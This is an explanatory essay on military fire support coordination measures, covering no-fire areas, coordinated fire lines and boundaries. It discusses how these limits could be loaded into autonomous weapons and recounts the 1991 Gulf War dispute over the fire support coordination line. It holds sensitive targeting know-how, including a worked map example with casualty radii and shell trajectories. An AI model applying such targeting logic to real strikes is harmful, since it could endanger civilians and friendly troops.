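# Fire support coordination measures and engagement zones as limits on delegated military action

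## How armies tell subordinates what they may do without asking

Fire support coordination measures are lines, areas and volumes of airspace that a military headquarters marks on the map to show where its own side may shoot freely, where it must coordinate first and where it may not shoot. In an air defence engagement zone, one named type of weapon has responsibility for engagements. Both let a junior commander attack without asking permission each time, within limits a senior commander has already set. Armies devised these limits for people, but engineers can now load them into weapons that pick their own targets, so the limits have become part of the dispute over autonomous weapons.

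Suppose a howitzer battery supports an infantry brigade that holds a stretch of farmland. The battery's drone finds what looks like an enemy mortar carrier parked behind a barn, 400 metres beyond the line that separates the brigade from its neighbour. The target is well within the guns' 20-kilometre range. The mortar crew may drive off in five minutes, and the captain commanding the battery needs to know whether she may fire without telling anyone, may fire as long as she tells someone, or has to ask and wait for an answer.

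A commander who wants to fire across a boundary usually has to ask first. A permissive measure over the ground on the other side, which removes the need for further coordination, could let her fire after only giving notice, or without notice. A restrictive measure could prohibit the shot altogether, even on her own side of the boundary.

### Purpose and limits

The US Army and most NATO armies delegate through what they call mission command. A superior gives a subordinate a task, the reason for it and the limits on it, and the subordinate chooses the means. If the plan no longer fits events, the subordinate acts on the reason for the task. The method has roots in nineteenth-century Prussia, and the case for it has stayed much the same. The person nearest the fighting usually knows more about it than headquarters does, and asking takes time. *MCTP 3-10F*, a U.S. Marine Corps manual on fire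 support coordination in infantry units, starts from the same view of war as full of friction, uncertainty and rapid change.

Authority over fires (the use of guns, rockets, bombs, missiles and armed drones against targets) passes downward in the same way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019), a manual for all the US services, gives the authority to engage targets to the joint force commander responsible for the operational area, who may delegate it to subordinates. Some targets appear too late for the normal planning process, which takes hours or days, and leave a headquarters only minutes to respond. For these, the Joint Chiefs allow that even a single aircrew might carry out every step, from finding the target to assessing the damage, and hold the authority to engage as well.

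A subordinate may act without asking only within set limits, so she must be able to check those limits herself, at night and over a bad radio. She can tell whether a target is on her side of a line, but not whether the brigade commander would mind her striking it. But a limit that is easy to check is also crude, because a line the staff drew at noon does not reflect the position of a patrol that set out at three.

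Orders also carry more force than manuals. The Joint Chiefs describe their doctrine as official advice, with the commander's judgment taking priority, and they direct US commanders in a coalition to follow the alliance's procedures where the United States has ratified them. But when a headquarters sets a boundary or a no-fire area in an order, subordinates must observe it whatever the manual advises.

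### Law, rules of engagement, control measures, identification

Four separate things decide whether the battery may fire, and people outside armies (and sometimes inside them) run them together.

The law of war binds everyone, and no headquarters can waive it. Attackers must aim only at military objectives, take feasible precautions, and hold back when the civilian harm they expect would be excessive against the military advantage. An enemy mortar carrier is a military objective wherever it stands, and expected harm to a family in the farmhouse next to the barn counts the same on either side of a brigade boundary. The captain's legal obligations are therefore the same 400 metres beyond the line as 400 metres short of it.

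Rules of engagement are orders on when and how a force may use its weapons. Commanders issue them, usually under political direction, and may make them stricter than the law but never more permissive. They can change overnight. If the current rules say that only the brigade commander may approve artillery fire within 500 metres of an inhabited house, a captain may not shell a target there without that approval, even if the target is lawful.

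Control measures govern where and when a unit may act and whose agreement it needs. They exist mainly to keep a force from hitting its own troops and to keep its plan coordinated. In this case, the captain has to ask because the neighbouring brigade has four scouts in a ditch 200 metres from the barn. She cannot see them, and the rules of engagement do not mention them.

Identification is a finding of fact, so no headquarters can grant it. The Joint Chiefs require forces to acquire and identify the intended target before they release a weapon, even when they have only minutes to act. Even if the law and the rules of engagement allow a shot, and a neighbouring unit has confirmed that its scouts are clear, the battery will kill friendly soldiers if the target behind a barn is the neighbour's own recovery vehicle, covered by a tarpaulin, which its staff forgot to plot. The neighbour's confirmation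 is some evidence of what is behind the barn, but it is a poor substitute for observing the target directly.

Rules of engagement, identification requirements, control measures and the law are easy to confuse because they overlap. Rules of engagement often set how sure a shooter must be of a target's identity. A restricted circle around a hospital looks like any other control measure on the map, though it comes from the law. The Joint Chiefs cleared up one such confusion in the 2019 edition, which separates the no-strike list from the restricted target list; the 2014 edition had handled them together. A no-strike list holds things that the law or the rules of engagement protect, such as that hospital. A restricted target list holds valid targets that the commander has limited for his own reasons, such as a bridge he hopes to cross next week. He can lift his restriction on the bridge, but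 he cannot lift the hospital's protection for convenience.

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also separates the sources of restraint, requiring anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon to comply with the law of war, treaties, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement. Its term "unintended engagement" covers force against anything that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. A strike can therefore be lawful and within the rules of engagement but still count as an unintended engagement.

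### Whose ground it is

An area of operations is the ground that a commander assigns to a subordinate, and boundaries mark its edges. Inside those boundaries, the subordinate may move and fire as she sees fit unless a higher headquarters has restricted her. To fire across a boundary, she needs the agreement of the unit on the other side. This works because the unit that holds a piece of ground is most likely to know who is on it, so a captain who cannot tell who is across the boundary knows whom to call.

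Every measure has an establishing headquarters, the command that set it and can change, suspend or cancel it. For example, when a division sets the boundary between two brigades, one brigade can let the other fire a particular mission into its area, but neither can move the boundary, even if both want to. A request to fire across the boundary therefore goes to the neighbouring brigade, and a request to move it goes to the division. An urgent request sent to the wrong headquarters is delayed by minutes.

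Clearance of fires is the check that a planned shot will not endanger friendly forces or break a measure in force. For the mortar carrier it would go roughly like this. The brigade's fire support staff plot the target, see that it lies across the boundary, and look for any restrictive measure that covers it. They call the neighbour, whose staff look for their own troops near the barn and find the scouts. Someone also has to clear the airspace, since a shell fired at a target 15 kilometres away passes through heights that helicopters and drones use. Some permissive measures remove the need to coordinate on the ground, but the airspace must still be coordinated. The neighbour then approves, refuses, or asks for a few minutes to pull the scouts back.

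Much of the work of clearing fires can be done before any target appears. The U.S. Army's *Fire Support* (2011), since superseded, covered clearance alongside rehearsals in its section on preparation, before turning to execution. (The reading list in the Field Artillery Association's *Counterfire at the Corps and Division* gives a 2024 edition.) In 2019 the Joint Chiefs similarly added cross-boundary coordination procedures to the matters that a joint force commander's guidance should settle. A brigade that has already agreed with its neighbour on a radio channel, a form of words and a person to answer may clear a shot at an enemy mortar crew before the crew leaves, but one that starts looking for the neighbour's frequency when its drone spots the crew probably won't.

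### Agreed rules and live direction

Airspace controllers keep friendly forces out of each other's path in two ways, and the distinction applies well enough to artillery. Procedural control relies on rules that everyone has agreed and published beforehand, such as which route to fly, below what height and between what hours, so it needs no live contact. Positive control relies on identifying and tracking each aircraft and directing it in flight by voice or data link.

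Procedural control wastes space because its rules must cover the worst case. If a helicopter route is closed to shells for an hour, the guns cannot fire through it during that time, even if the helicopter passes in four minutes. A controller tracking the helicopter live could let the guns fire as soon as it had passed. But live control depends on working radar and radio, and when they fail, crews fall back on the published rules.

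The battery works under procedural and positive control at once. The rule against firing over the boundary without agreement is procedural. When the neighbour's duty officer checks his scouts' current positions on a screen and answers the call, he is exercising something close to positive control. Without the radio, only the rule remains, so the captain holds her fire. But if the mortar is shelling the neighbour's infantry in front of her, she knows what the operation is for and may decide to fire and answer for it afterwards. Mission command leaves some room for such judgment, though a boundary is about the worst place to exercise it, because she cannot see the neighbour's troops on the far side.

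### Weapons that select their own targets

US policy classifies weapons by how much a person still has to decide after activating them. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces the definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves but let an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended, once activated, to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, though it may track, identify and prioritise targets, time the shot and home in by itself. A fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous if its crew's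 tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when its seeker switches on.

The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific" target group, but not a particular model of tank. An operator who sends a weapon against one particular column has therefore selected a target. If the operator instead sends it against any tank of a given model inside a given map square, the weapon is autonomous, because the operator has not selected a target. The map square and the description of the tank then determine what the weapon may attack, as a person's choice of target used to.

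Missions can shift from one kind of order to the other. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, describes a brigade launching a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Under the present wording, it is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt single tanks presumed to have belonged to the formation, even if the drones stay inside the area their operators assigned.

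Hardware alone does not determine the category either. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", meaning one who supervises and can intervene, and the drones can run a whole mission by themselves. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision to engage. Just Security takes this to mean that a weapon that could be autonomous is reportedly being used as a semi-autonomous one, through choices of design and procedure. That seems right, and it means that an order or a software setting can move the same drone from one category to another overnight. The category matters because Pentagon policy requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but not semi-autonomous weapons or some supervised defensive ones. The policy dates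 from 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the definitions given here come from its 2023 text. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update that text, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

Jamming has made limits fixed in advance more important, because an operator who loses the link to a weapon cannot confirm its target or call off its attack. In Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, according to Just Security, operators still picked the target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its path and strike after losing the signal. Russia had by then fielded the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly find, choose and attack a target with no radio contact. The claim that it is autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral source, but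 jamming creates a clear incentive to build such a weapon.

A captain whose radio has failed can still reason from the purpose of the operation, but a weapon that has lost contact has only what its operators loaded before launch. The Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended, and otherwise to break off or get further input from the operator. When jamming blocks that input, the weapon has to break off by itself. It can do so only if someone gave it limits of time and place before launch that it can check with its own clock and sensors.

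## Permissive and restrictive measures

Military staffs already draw most of the geographic limits that an engineer might load into a weapon. Each appears on the map as a line or shape, labeled with an abbreviation, the headquarters that established it and the time it takes effect. The Joint Chiefs define these limits in an appendix to their 2019 manual, sorting them into permissive measures, which speed up attacks, and restrictive measures, which protect friendly forces. The U.S. Army's 2011 manual, since superseded, also listed civilians, facilities and terrain among the things restrictive measures protect.

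### Coordinated fire lines and free-fire areas

A coordinated fire line is a line beyond which conventional surface-to-surface weapons may fire at any time, within the boundaries of the headquarters that set it, without further coordination. The permission applies to howitzers, mortars and tank guns, but not aircraft, and gunners must still coordinate the airspace their shells pass through. A brigade or division commander usually sets the line, though a battalion commander can, especially in a landing from the sea.

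A coordinated fire line removes the need for coordination only within the boundaries of the headquarters that sets it. If the captain's brigade sets the line, the division's guns may fire beyond it into the brigade's area without calling the brigade first. Her battery must still coordinate before firing into the neighbouring brigade's area. Only a line set by the division can remove that requirement, because the division's boundaries enclose both brigades.

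The line should lie as close to the establishing unit as possible without hindering that unit's own troops. *Effective Lethal Fires at Brigade* (Tellado and Woods, 2025) describes how it moves at the US Army's National Training Center in California, where both authors train visiting brigades. The division sets the first line, since it arrives first and does the early firing. Once the brigade attacks, the line shifts out to the brigade's forward boundary and stays there until the brigade asks for it closer. A distant line leaves the brigade in control of every shell that lands in its area, while a close one lets the division hit enemy guns without first coordinating with the brigade. With a close line, the brigade has to keep its patrols behind it or protect them with a restrictive measure.

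A free-fire area is an area into which any weapon system, including aircraft, may fire without further coordination with the headquarters that established it. Pilots may also jettison bombs there. Only a commander with authority over the ground may establish one, usually a division commander or someone more senior.

The fire support coordination line and the kill box are also permissive, and both exist largely to settle who controls air attacks. For its own forces, the Marine Corps adds a battlefield coordination line, set by the commander of the combined Marine air and ground force. Marine aircraft may attack ground targets between this line and the fire support coordination line without approval from the ground commander who holds the area.

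### No-fire areas and other restrictions

A no-fire area is an area into which nobody may deliver fires or their effects. A unit of any size may set one. According to *Fire Support Planning II*, a U.S. Marine Corps handout for new officers, no-fire areas are usually meant to protect civilians, and the host nation typically chooses the locations, which the arriving commander settles with local authorities.

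The prohibition has two exceptions. The establishing headquarters may approve fires into the area one mission at a time. If an enemy force inside the area attacks a friendly force, the commander under attack may also fire back when his troops need immediate protection. The second exception does not apply to an enemy unit that is only hiding there.

Manuals differ on how much force a commander may use when his troops are fired on from a no-fire area. The Joint Chiefs limit him to the minimal force needed to defend his troops, while the Marine handout allows him to "respond in kind" if he has no time to coordinate. Suppose a sniper in a hospital's grounds pins down a platoon. Responding in kind means rifle fire, which may not be enough to free the platoon, whereas the joint wording would allow a mortar if nothing less would work. But if the enemy fires mortars, responding in kind permits mortars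 even where smoke and a quick withdrawal would have saved everyone. The joint manual takes precedence when a service publication conflicts with it, so the minimal-force wording should govern.

A restrictive fire area allows some fires and forbids others, and anyone who wants to exceed the restrictions must first coordinate with the headquarters that set them. The Marine handout shows two examples, one forbidding shells that scatter bomblets and the other forbidding all indirect fire. A battalion or larger unit normally sets these areas, and it can arrange one in advance and activate it when a patrol moves in. The handout advises making the area large enough for the patrol to manoeuvre, but no larger, because a larger area also gives the enemy more shelter.

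A restrictive fire line separates two converging friendly forces, and neither may send fires or their effects across it without coordinating with the other. The commander over both forces sets the line, usually nearer to the stationary force so that the moving one has more room to shoot. According to the Marine handout, the commander may delegate this task. The force at risk must consent to fires across the line, whereas the headquarters that set a no-fire area must consent to fires into it.

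An airspace coordination area is a block or corridor of air in which friendly aircraft are reasonably safe from friendly shells. A formal one has a floor, a ceiling, a width and effective times, and the airspace control authority sets it at a commander's request. When time is short, a battalion or higher headquarters can approve an informal one, which separates aircraft from shells by altitude, distance or timing. The Joint Chiefs also list the zone of fire as restrictive. This is a stretch of ground assigned to a particular artillery unit or warship, which is responsible for the targets there.

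### Boundaries and the combined rule

A unit boundary is both permissive and restrictive. It is permissive on the captain's own side and restrictive on the far side, where she needs the neighbouring brigade's agreement to fire. For that brigade, the sides are reversed.

A boundary's restriction is less strict than a no-fire area's. In certain situations, the Joint Chiefs allow a commander to fire across a boundary without coordination at an enemy he has positively identified. When he has no time to call, they want him to use direct fire or fire that someone is observing. The captain could meet the observation condition because her drone is watching the barn. She could not yet meet the identification condition, because the drone has shown her only something that looks like a mortar carrier.

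Put together, the measures give a rule for when a unit may fire without asking anyone. The target must lie in the unit's own area or under a permissive measure, no restrictive measure may cover the shot, and the shot must pass the checks on target, authority and law:

cleared = (own area OR permissive) AND (NOT restrictive) AND target AND authority AND law

The target check covers friendly troops near the aim point, even in the unit's own area. Tellado and Woods point out that a brigade still has to clear the ground before firing artillery short of its coordinated fire line, where its own soldiers are. The restrictive check covers the point of impact, the spread of the effects around it and the path of the shell. A neighbouring unit can consent to fire into its area, and a headquarters can waive its own restriction.

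The NOT in the formula assumes that a restriction overrides a permission wherever they overlap. Doctrine supports this piecemeal. The Army's 2011 manual states it explicitly for kill boxes, inside which restrictive measures "always have priority". The Joint Chiefs let a unit fire freely within its boundaries "unless otherwise restricted". Their appendix on measures gives no such rule for free-fire areas and coordinated fire lines, but the definitions lead to the same result. A no-fire area has two exceptions, and an overlapping free-fire area is not one of them. In 2011 the Army also advised commanders to protect troops beyond the fire support coordination line with no-fire and restrictive fire areas, which would be pointless if the permissive line took priority.

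Because restrictive measures override permissive ones, it is easier to forbid fire than to permit it. Any unit may set a no-fire area, and one that a company sets around its observation post applies even inside a division's free-fire area. The officer who adds it need not check which permissive measures it overlaps. This asymmetry makes sense because a needless restriction usually results in a missed target, whereas a needless permission can kill a patrol. But restrictions accumulate if nobody cancels them, and gunners may eventually have very little ground they can fire into without calling someone first.

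### Four targets on one map

Take positions in kilometres east and north of the map's corner. The captain's brigade holds the ground from 0 to 10 east, and the neighbouring brigade holds 10 to 20. Both areas run 20 kilometres north, and both brigades belong to one division. The battery stands at (6, 1), and three measures are in force:

- The division's coordinated fire line runs across both brigades at 12 north.
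- A no-fire area with a radius of 500 metres surrounds a hospital at (4, 9).
- A helicopter corridor, set up as a formal airspace coordination area, runs from 5 to 15 east between 10 and 11 north. Its floor is 300 feet and its ceiling 4,000 feet (roughly 90 and 1,220 metres), the heights that the Joint Chiefs use in their sample drawing.

Assume that every target passes the checks on identity, authority and law.

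| Target | Position | Own area | Permissive measure | Restrictive measure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply truck | (3, 6) | Yes | None | None | Fire |
| Rocket launcher | (4.54, 9) | Yes | None | No-fire area | Do not fire |
| Mortar carrier | (10.4, 8) | No | None | None | Ask the neighbour |
| Howitzer | (10.4, 14) | No | Coordinated fire line | Airspace coordination area | Wait, or clear the airspace |

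The supply truck needs no call outside the brigade, whose staff have only to confirm that none of their own troops are near it.

The rocket launcher stands 40 metres outside the circular no-fire area around the hospital. The Marine handout gives a howitzer shell an effective casualty radius of 50 metres (roughly, the distance within which a burst is likely to hit people in the open), so its effects would reach 10 metres into the no-fire area. An 81 mm mortar has a radius of 35 metres, so its effects would nominally stop 5 metres short. No sensible officer would rely on that margin, because mortar bombs routinely miss by more than that and some fragments fly well past the casualty radius.

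The mortar carrier behind the barn is 400 metres over the boundary. No measure prohibits the shot, but none permits it either, because the carrier is 4 kilometres short of the division's line, so the captain has to call for clearance.

The enemy howitzer is also on the neighbour's ground, but it is beyond the division's coordinated fire line, so the captain doesn't need to ask the neighbour. However, the shell's flight path crosses the corridor. The shell travels 13.7 kilometres and, on a flat trajectory, peaks at perhaps 1,200 metres. If its path is roughly a parabola, it enters the corridor about 9.5 kilometres from the gun at a height of 1,020 metres and leaves it a kilometre later at 850 metres, which is inside the closed block. The captain can wait for the corridor to expire or ask the airspace controller for a gap. She can also raise the barrel and fire over the corridor's ceiling,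 provided that the controller has nothing flying above it.

### Ground that no measure covers

None of the three measures covers the supply truck or the mortar carrier, but the captain may shell only one of them because the boundary determines what is allowed when no other measure applies.

In computer security, a default-allow system admits every request that no rule blocks, and a default-deny system blocks every request that no rule admits. A public website admits everyone except a few banned addresses, while a payroll database admits only the clerks on its list. Many systems also let an explicit refusal override an explicit permission, much as a no-fire area overrides a free-fire area. A fire support map uses both defaults, since unmarked ground is open to fire inside the unit's boundary and closed outside it.

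The comparison fails for refusals, because the database's refusal is final, while the mortar carrier can ask the neighbouring unit for permission and may get it within a minute. When areas of operations do not touch, the higher headquarters is responsible for the space between them, so a gunner who wants to fire there can ask that headquarters. A simple software rule returns only yes or no, unless its designers add a third answer, to ask for permission, and a working way to do so.

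Unmarked ground inside the boundary is the more dangerous kind. The Joint Chiefs tell staffs to build measures from the no-strike and restricted target lists, and warn that failing to do so may kill or injure civilians. A clinic on the no-strike list with no circle drawn around it looks like an empty field on the map. Staffs do not normally draw informal airspace coordination areas on maps either. An officer may remember the clinic or hear radio traffic from helicopters in such an area, but a machine that has only the drawn measures will treat both places as open to fire.

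Drone makers choose between the same two defaults. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022), a safety study of an experimental flight controller, describes geofences as keep-in or keep-out zones, usually polygons, rectangles or circles. A drone with only keep-out zones may fly anywhere not on its list, while one with a keep-in zone may not leave it. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) also describes a combined type, which keeps a drone inside its operator's area and out of any no-fly zones within it. This is nearly the captain's rule without the permissive measures. It has the same weakness over the clinic, and it works only with an up-to-date database.

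An engineer can remove that weakness by applying default-deny everywhere, so that a weapon may attack only inside areas that somebody has deliberately opened. The drawback is that an enemy who drives 50 metres out of an open area becomes safe. This seems acceptable for a weapon that cannot call anyone, because a forgotten entry then leads to a missed target instead of a strike on a clinic. However, default-deny does not protect a clinic that the staff overlooked when they opened the area around it.

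### What "permissive" leaves in place

A permissive measure does not authorize killing everyone in the area it covers, though people sometimes read it that way, and the term "free-fire area" can encourage the mistake. The Joint Chiefs attach the same warning to the coordinated fire line, the battlefield coordination line, the free-fire area and the kill box: designating one "is not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area". Fires there must still comply with the rules of engagement and the law of war. A farmer who stays behind in a free-fire area is still a civilian, and the measure does not help a captain determine whether the people beside a truck are soldiers.

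The definition of a free-fire area also waives coordination only with the headquarters that established it. If a shell's effects would spill into another unit's ground, the firing unit must still consult that unit.

A permissive measure removes a safeguard along with the need to call the neighbouring unit. When a captain calls to clear a target, the neighbour's staff may recognise the "mortar carrier" he reports as their own recovery vehicle. Beyond a coordinated fire line, nobody makes that check at the moment of firing. The headquarters judged that no friendly troops were there when it drew the line, so the safety of a vehicle that has since strayed across depends entirely on the captain identifying it correctly.

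## The fire support coordination line and the 1991 dispute

A land commander, usually at corps level or above, draws a fire support coordination line across the ground ahead of his troops. Short of the line, he controls every attack, whichever service makes it. Beyond it, an attacker only has to inform him and any other affected commander early enough for them to keep their own people clear. The US Army Third Infantry Division's report on the 2003 invasion of Iraq quotes the joint manual then in force, which allows an attacker who cannot reach these commanders to attack anyway in exceptional circumstances, though he then runs a greater risk of hitting his own side.

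The manual left some doubt about whether a commander who had to be informed of an attack could also refuse it. If he could, informing him would be the same as asking him. The manual also required attacks beyond the line to fit the land commander's priorities and timing, and the division took this to mean that its commander could refuse some of them.

### Why each service wants the line in a different place

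Suppose an enemy column is driving along a road 60 kilometres ahead of a corps, and either a flight of bombers or the corps's long-range rocket battery could hit it. If the line lies 30 kilometres out, the pilots may attack once they have told the corps, and the battery may fire once it has told the air headquarters. If the line lies 100 kilometres out, the corps can fire its battery after only the usual airspace check, but the pilots need the corps's approval and usually a forward air controller, who directs the attack from the ground or another aircraft. With the nearest friendly troops 60 kilometres away, there may be no controller available.

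The closer the fire support coordination line is to friendly troops, the more of the battlefield aircraft can attack freely and the less is left to the corps. The Army sees the line as permissive because any weapon may be used beyond it. For pilots it is mainly a restriction, because they may not attack short of it on their own authority. In 1991 the Air Force also made it restrictive for the Army by requiring gunners to get clearance before firing beyond it.

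Air Force officers had two reasons for this. A rocket fired at the column flies through airspace where pilots are busy with their own targets and the enemy's missiles. And a corps that fires without asking may use its missiles on something that aircraft have already destroyed. The Army answers that enemy launchers move while the clearance goes through, and that a corps commander has to weaken the forces he will meet in two days. *Integrating Joint Operations Beyond the FSCL* (Hall, 1997) sets out both official positions. The Air Force held that the air commander controls joint attacks beyond the line, regardless of boundaries. The Army held that a ground commander controls fires inside his own boundaries, which usually run well past the line. Hall, an Army artillery officer, found support for both positions in the joint manuals of the day.

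For decades the contradiction hardly mattered. Laughbaum (1999), in *Synchronizing Airpower and Firepower in the Deep Battle*, traces the line to a "bomb safety line" that the Army adopted in 1948, after Allied bombers had hit their own troops in Normandy. It got its present name in 1961. By the late 1970s the Army usually drew it at the limit of its artillery, 10 to 20 kilometres out, and only the Air Force had weapons that could strike beyond it. Then the Army acquired the Apache attack helicopter and a long-range missile, ATACMS, which together extended its reach from 40 or 50 kilometres to more than 150, by Hall's figures. The joint definition of 1989 did not fix a distance, but Francis (1993), in *Is Current Fire Support Doctrine for the Deep Battle Effective*, quotes a NATO manual that called for the line to be as close to the leading troops as the situation allowed.

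### January 1991: the line on the Saudi border

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, and the US-led coalition began bombing on 17 January 1991, five weeks before its ground attack. General Norman Schwarzkopf commanded the whole theatre and, unusually, also its land forces. His staff put the line on the Saudi border, which left Lieutenant General Charles Horner, the air commander, free to bomb anywhere north of it.

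VII Corps, the main American armoured force, had come from Germany, where it had trained to plan its own deep battle with aircraft allotted to it. Now it had to clear every shot across the border with Horner's headquarters. *The Fire Support Coordination Line* (Zook, 1992), a thesis by an Army artillery major on how the corps used the line, reports that clearance took between 30 minutes and two hours. After the ground war had begun, one rocket battalion reported eight targets in range, waited more than an hour, and received clearance for two.

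The corps had partly chosen this. Its planners kept the line close because the Air Force would not fly short of it, and aircraft were destroying many of the targets the corps wanted destroyed. Zook concedes that the restriction did little harm during the air campaign. When the corps wanted to conduct artillery raids across the border, it moved the line beyond the raid area, fired, and moved it back.

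For the Marines, on the coast to the east, a near line let friendly aircraft come too close. On 23 January an Air Force A-10, a ground-attack jet, strafed Marines at an observation post on the border and hit nobody. The next day an A-10 made repeated passes at a Marine reconnaissance convoy, damaging two vehicles and wounding a Marine and a sailor. *Marines and the Air Tasking Order*, an account from a history of the campaign, describes how Lieutenant General Walter Boomer, the Marine commander, responded by moving the line several thousand metres farther into Kuwait and sending Marine liaison officers to the A-10 squadrons. Moving the line meant that pilots needed approval for attacks near his men. The liaison officers gave the squadrons someone who knew where his men were, which addresses the cause more directly, since a pilot who has misjudged his own position can misjudge which side of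 a line he is on.

### 27 February 1991

The ground attack began on 24 February. Besides freeing Kuwait, its main aim was to destroy the Republican Guard, the best divisions in the Iraqi army. Corps staffs had drawn a series of lines in advance, to take effect as the troops moved forward. Zook's maps show VII Corps's line in nine successive positions between noon on 23 February and the evening of 27 February.

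Late on 26 February, five Guard divisions were crowded into about 4,400 square kilometres south of the Euphrates, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Escape* (2003). River crossings lay to their north and east, and two American corps were approaching from the west. At 1 a.m. on 27 February, both corps moved their fire support coordination lines much farther out, though Zook's records have VII Corps's line changing at 3 a.m. At 1:35 a.m. Baghdad radio ordered Iraqi troops out of Kuwait, and more columns headed north into the same area.

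XVIII Airborne Corps, the western of the two, began the day with its line 87 kilometres ahead of its troops, who were still 48 kilometres short of it when the day ended. Laughbaum places this line well north of the Euphrates, where the corps had no troops and no plans to send any. The corps commander, Lieutenant General Gary Luck, wanted Apaches to attack the Iraqis packed onto a causeway near the river. Because the line was beyond the causeway, he did not have to clear the mission with Horner. In Laughbaum's account, VII Corps moved its own line to the far side of the highway running north from Kuwait City, about 80 kilometres ahead of its leading troops, because its staff feared that aircraft would hit the troops as they advanced.

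Horner was sending some 1,200 sorties a day across the battlefield in pairs and fours. If no forward air controller had work for a flight, it flew on past the line and bombed there, often under the direction of a "killer scout", a pilot who knew the area. Most of the Guard was now short of the line, where a flight could attack only under a controller. The ground controllers were with troops tens of kilometres away, and most of the airborne ones were busy farther south in Kuwait, so pilots had to take their bombs elsewhere.

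Horner's headquarters objected immediately. Schwarzkopf moved XVIII Airborne Corps's line back south of the Euphrates after 15 hours. Laughbaum reports that Schwarzkopf left the other line in place because Lieutenant General Frederick Franks of VII Corps persuaded him to. It stayed there until the coalition stopped fighting at 8 a.m. on 28 February.

The Army could do little in the space it had reserved. VII Corps had sent Apaches forward twice on the previous night, but its ground attack stalled. Zook writes that the fleeing Iraqis were well beyond the reach of the corps's own weapons, though this was not strictly true of its ATACMS missiles. The corps had nobody watching the roads and only one ATACMS battery, which had engaged just 14 targets between 17 January and 12 February, ten of them air defence systems.

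### Two accounts of the same line

Zook agrees with the Air Force writers that the Guard was short of the line and out of any controller's sight, and that the aircraft did not come. He disagrees about who put the line there. Franks's operations officer told him that VII Corps had made frantic requests for air support on 27 February and could not get sorties approved. Zook blames Horner. He says Horner imposed a single line for the whole theatre that evening and still forbade attacks short of it without a controller. The line ran up the Kuwaiti coast to the Euphrates and then west along the river. Zook's map gives the line a time of 6 p.m., though the Army order announcing it went out at 10 p.m.

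The two accounts may describe the same line from the positions of different corps. *The Great Escape* also says that Horner got the lines changed late that day, and that the change opened only the ground north of the Euphrates, where there was little to hit. A line along the river was a move back for XVIII Airborne Corps, while a line on the coast may have been a move forward for VII Corps. This would explain why each side remembers the other pushing the line out, but not Laughbaum's report that Franks defended the coastal line in front of Schwarzkopf. As one would expect, the sources also tend to favor the service they are connected to. Laughbaum flew fighters, the magazine belongs to an Air Force association, and Zook's main witness was on Franks's staff.

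The timing helps a little in assigning responsibility. Whatever it did to VII Corps, Horner's line took effect at 6 p.m. or later, too late to explain much of what aircraft failed to do in daylight. According to Zook's own record, VII Corps had set its own line early that morning, so the corps commanders bear most of the responsibility for the daytime lines.

### How much the line mattered

The best numbers come from the Air Force's side. *The Great Escape* takes them from the *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, the official postwar study. Most of the Guard was in five kill boxes, the map squares that the air headquarters used to assign aircraft. Aircraft flew 161 strike sorties into these boxes on 25 February, 111 on 26 February and 54 on 27 February. On the last day, 28 of the sorties went into a box that lay largely beyond the line. Sorties fell by two thirds in two days, even though the enemy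 was bunched together and on the move. The distant lines are the most likely reason for most of the drop.

It is much less certain whether another hundred sorties would have destroyed the Guard. After thirty-eight days of bombing before the ground war, one of its armoured divisions, the Hammurabi, still had an estimated 77 per cent of its strength. However, the division's tanks had been dug in, and vehicles queuing at a causeway are far easier to hit.

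The line was one of several things that went wrong that day. Coalition commanders thought the Guard had already crossed the Euphrates. Franks halted his divisions at 6 p.m. to prepare a final attack. At 9 p.m. Schwarzkopf told a televised press briefing that the way out was closed, and within hours President Bush had ordered a cease-fire. When it took effect, much of the Guard was still south of the river. By 1 March its armoured units were nearly 100 kilometres north of Basra, and nobody had attacked them on the way.

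Estimates of how much got away are rough. Zook, citing a 1992 book by *U.S. News & World Report*, says that at least 50 to 60 per cent of the Guard divisions escaped with their equipment, and he blames the quarrel over the line. Laughbaum names the Hammurabi and Medina divisions among those that escaped. He quotes an Air Force planner who called the placing of VII Corps's line the worst mistake of the ground campaign. The evidence supports a more modest conclusion, that the lines protected the Guard from most air attack for the better part of a day and the cease-fire then let it leave. Fewer Iraqi tanks would have reached the crossings if the line had been nearer, though the two corps might have closed the crossings anyway with another day of fighting.

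### 2003: a line 140 kilometres out

During the advance on Baghdad in 2003, the fire support coordination line was about 140 kilometres ahead of the Third Infantry Division. The division read doctrine as normally placing the line 30 to 40 kilometres ahead, roughly the range of its own artillery. It asked for nearer lines and rarely got them, because V Corps, the headquarters above it, had Apaches and ATACMS that could reach much farther. The division called the ground between its own reach and the line a "dead space".

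The ground short of the line protected the enemy less than the pocket of 1991 had. V Corps flew Hunter drones over it and sent aircraft to attack whatever they found, including aircraft that would otherwise have returned without dropping their bombs. Beyond the line, the air headquarters took three or four days to strike a proposed target, and it once bombed 200 empty vehicle shelters. A distant line therefore need not protect the enemy if the headquarters controlling the ground short of it can see that ground and direct aircraft there.

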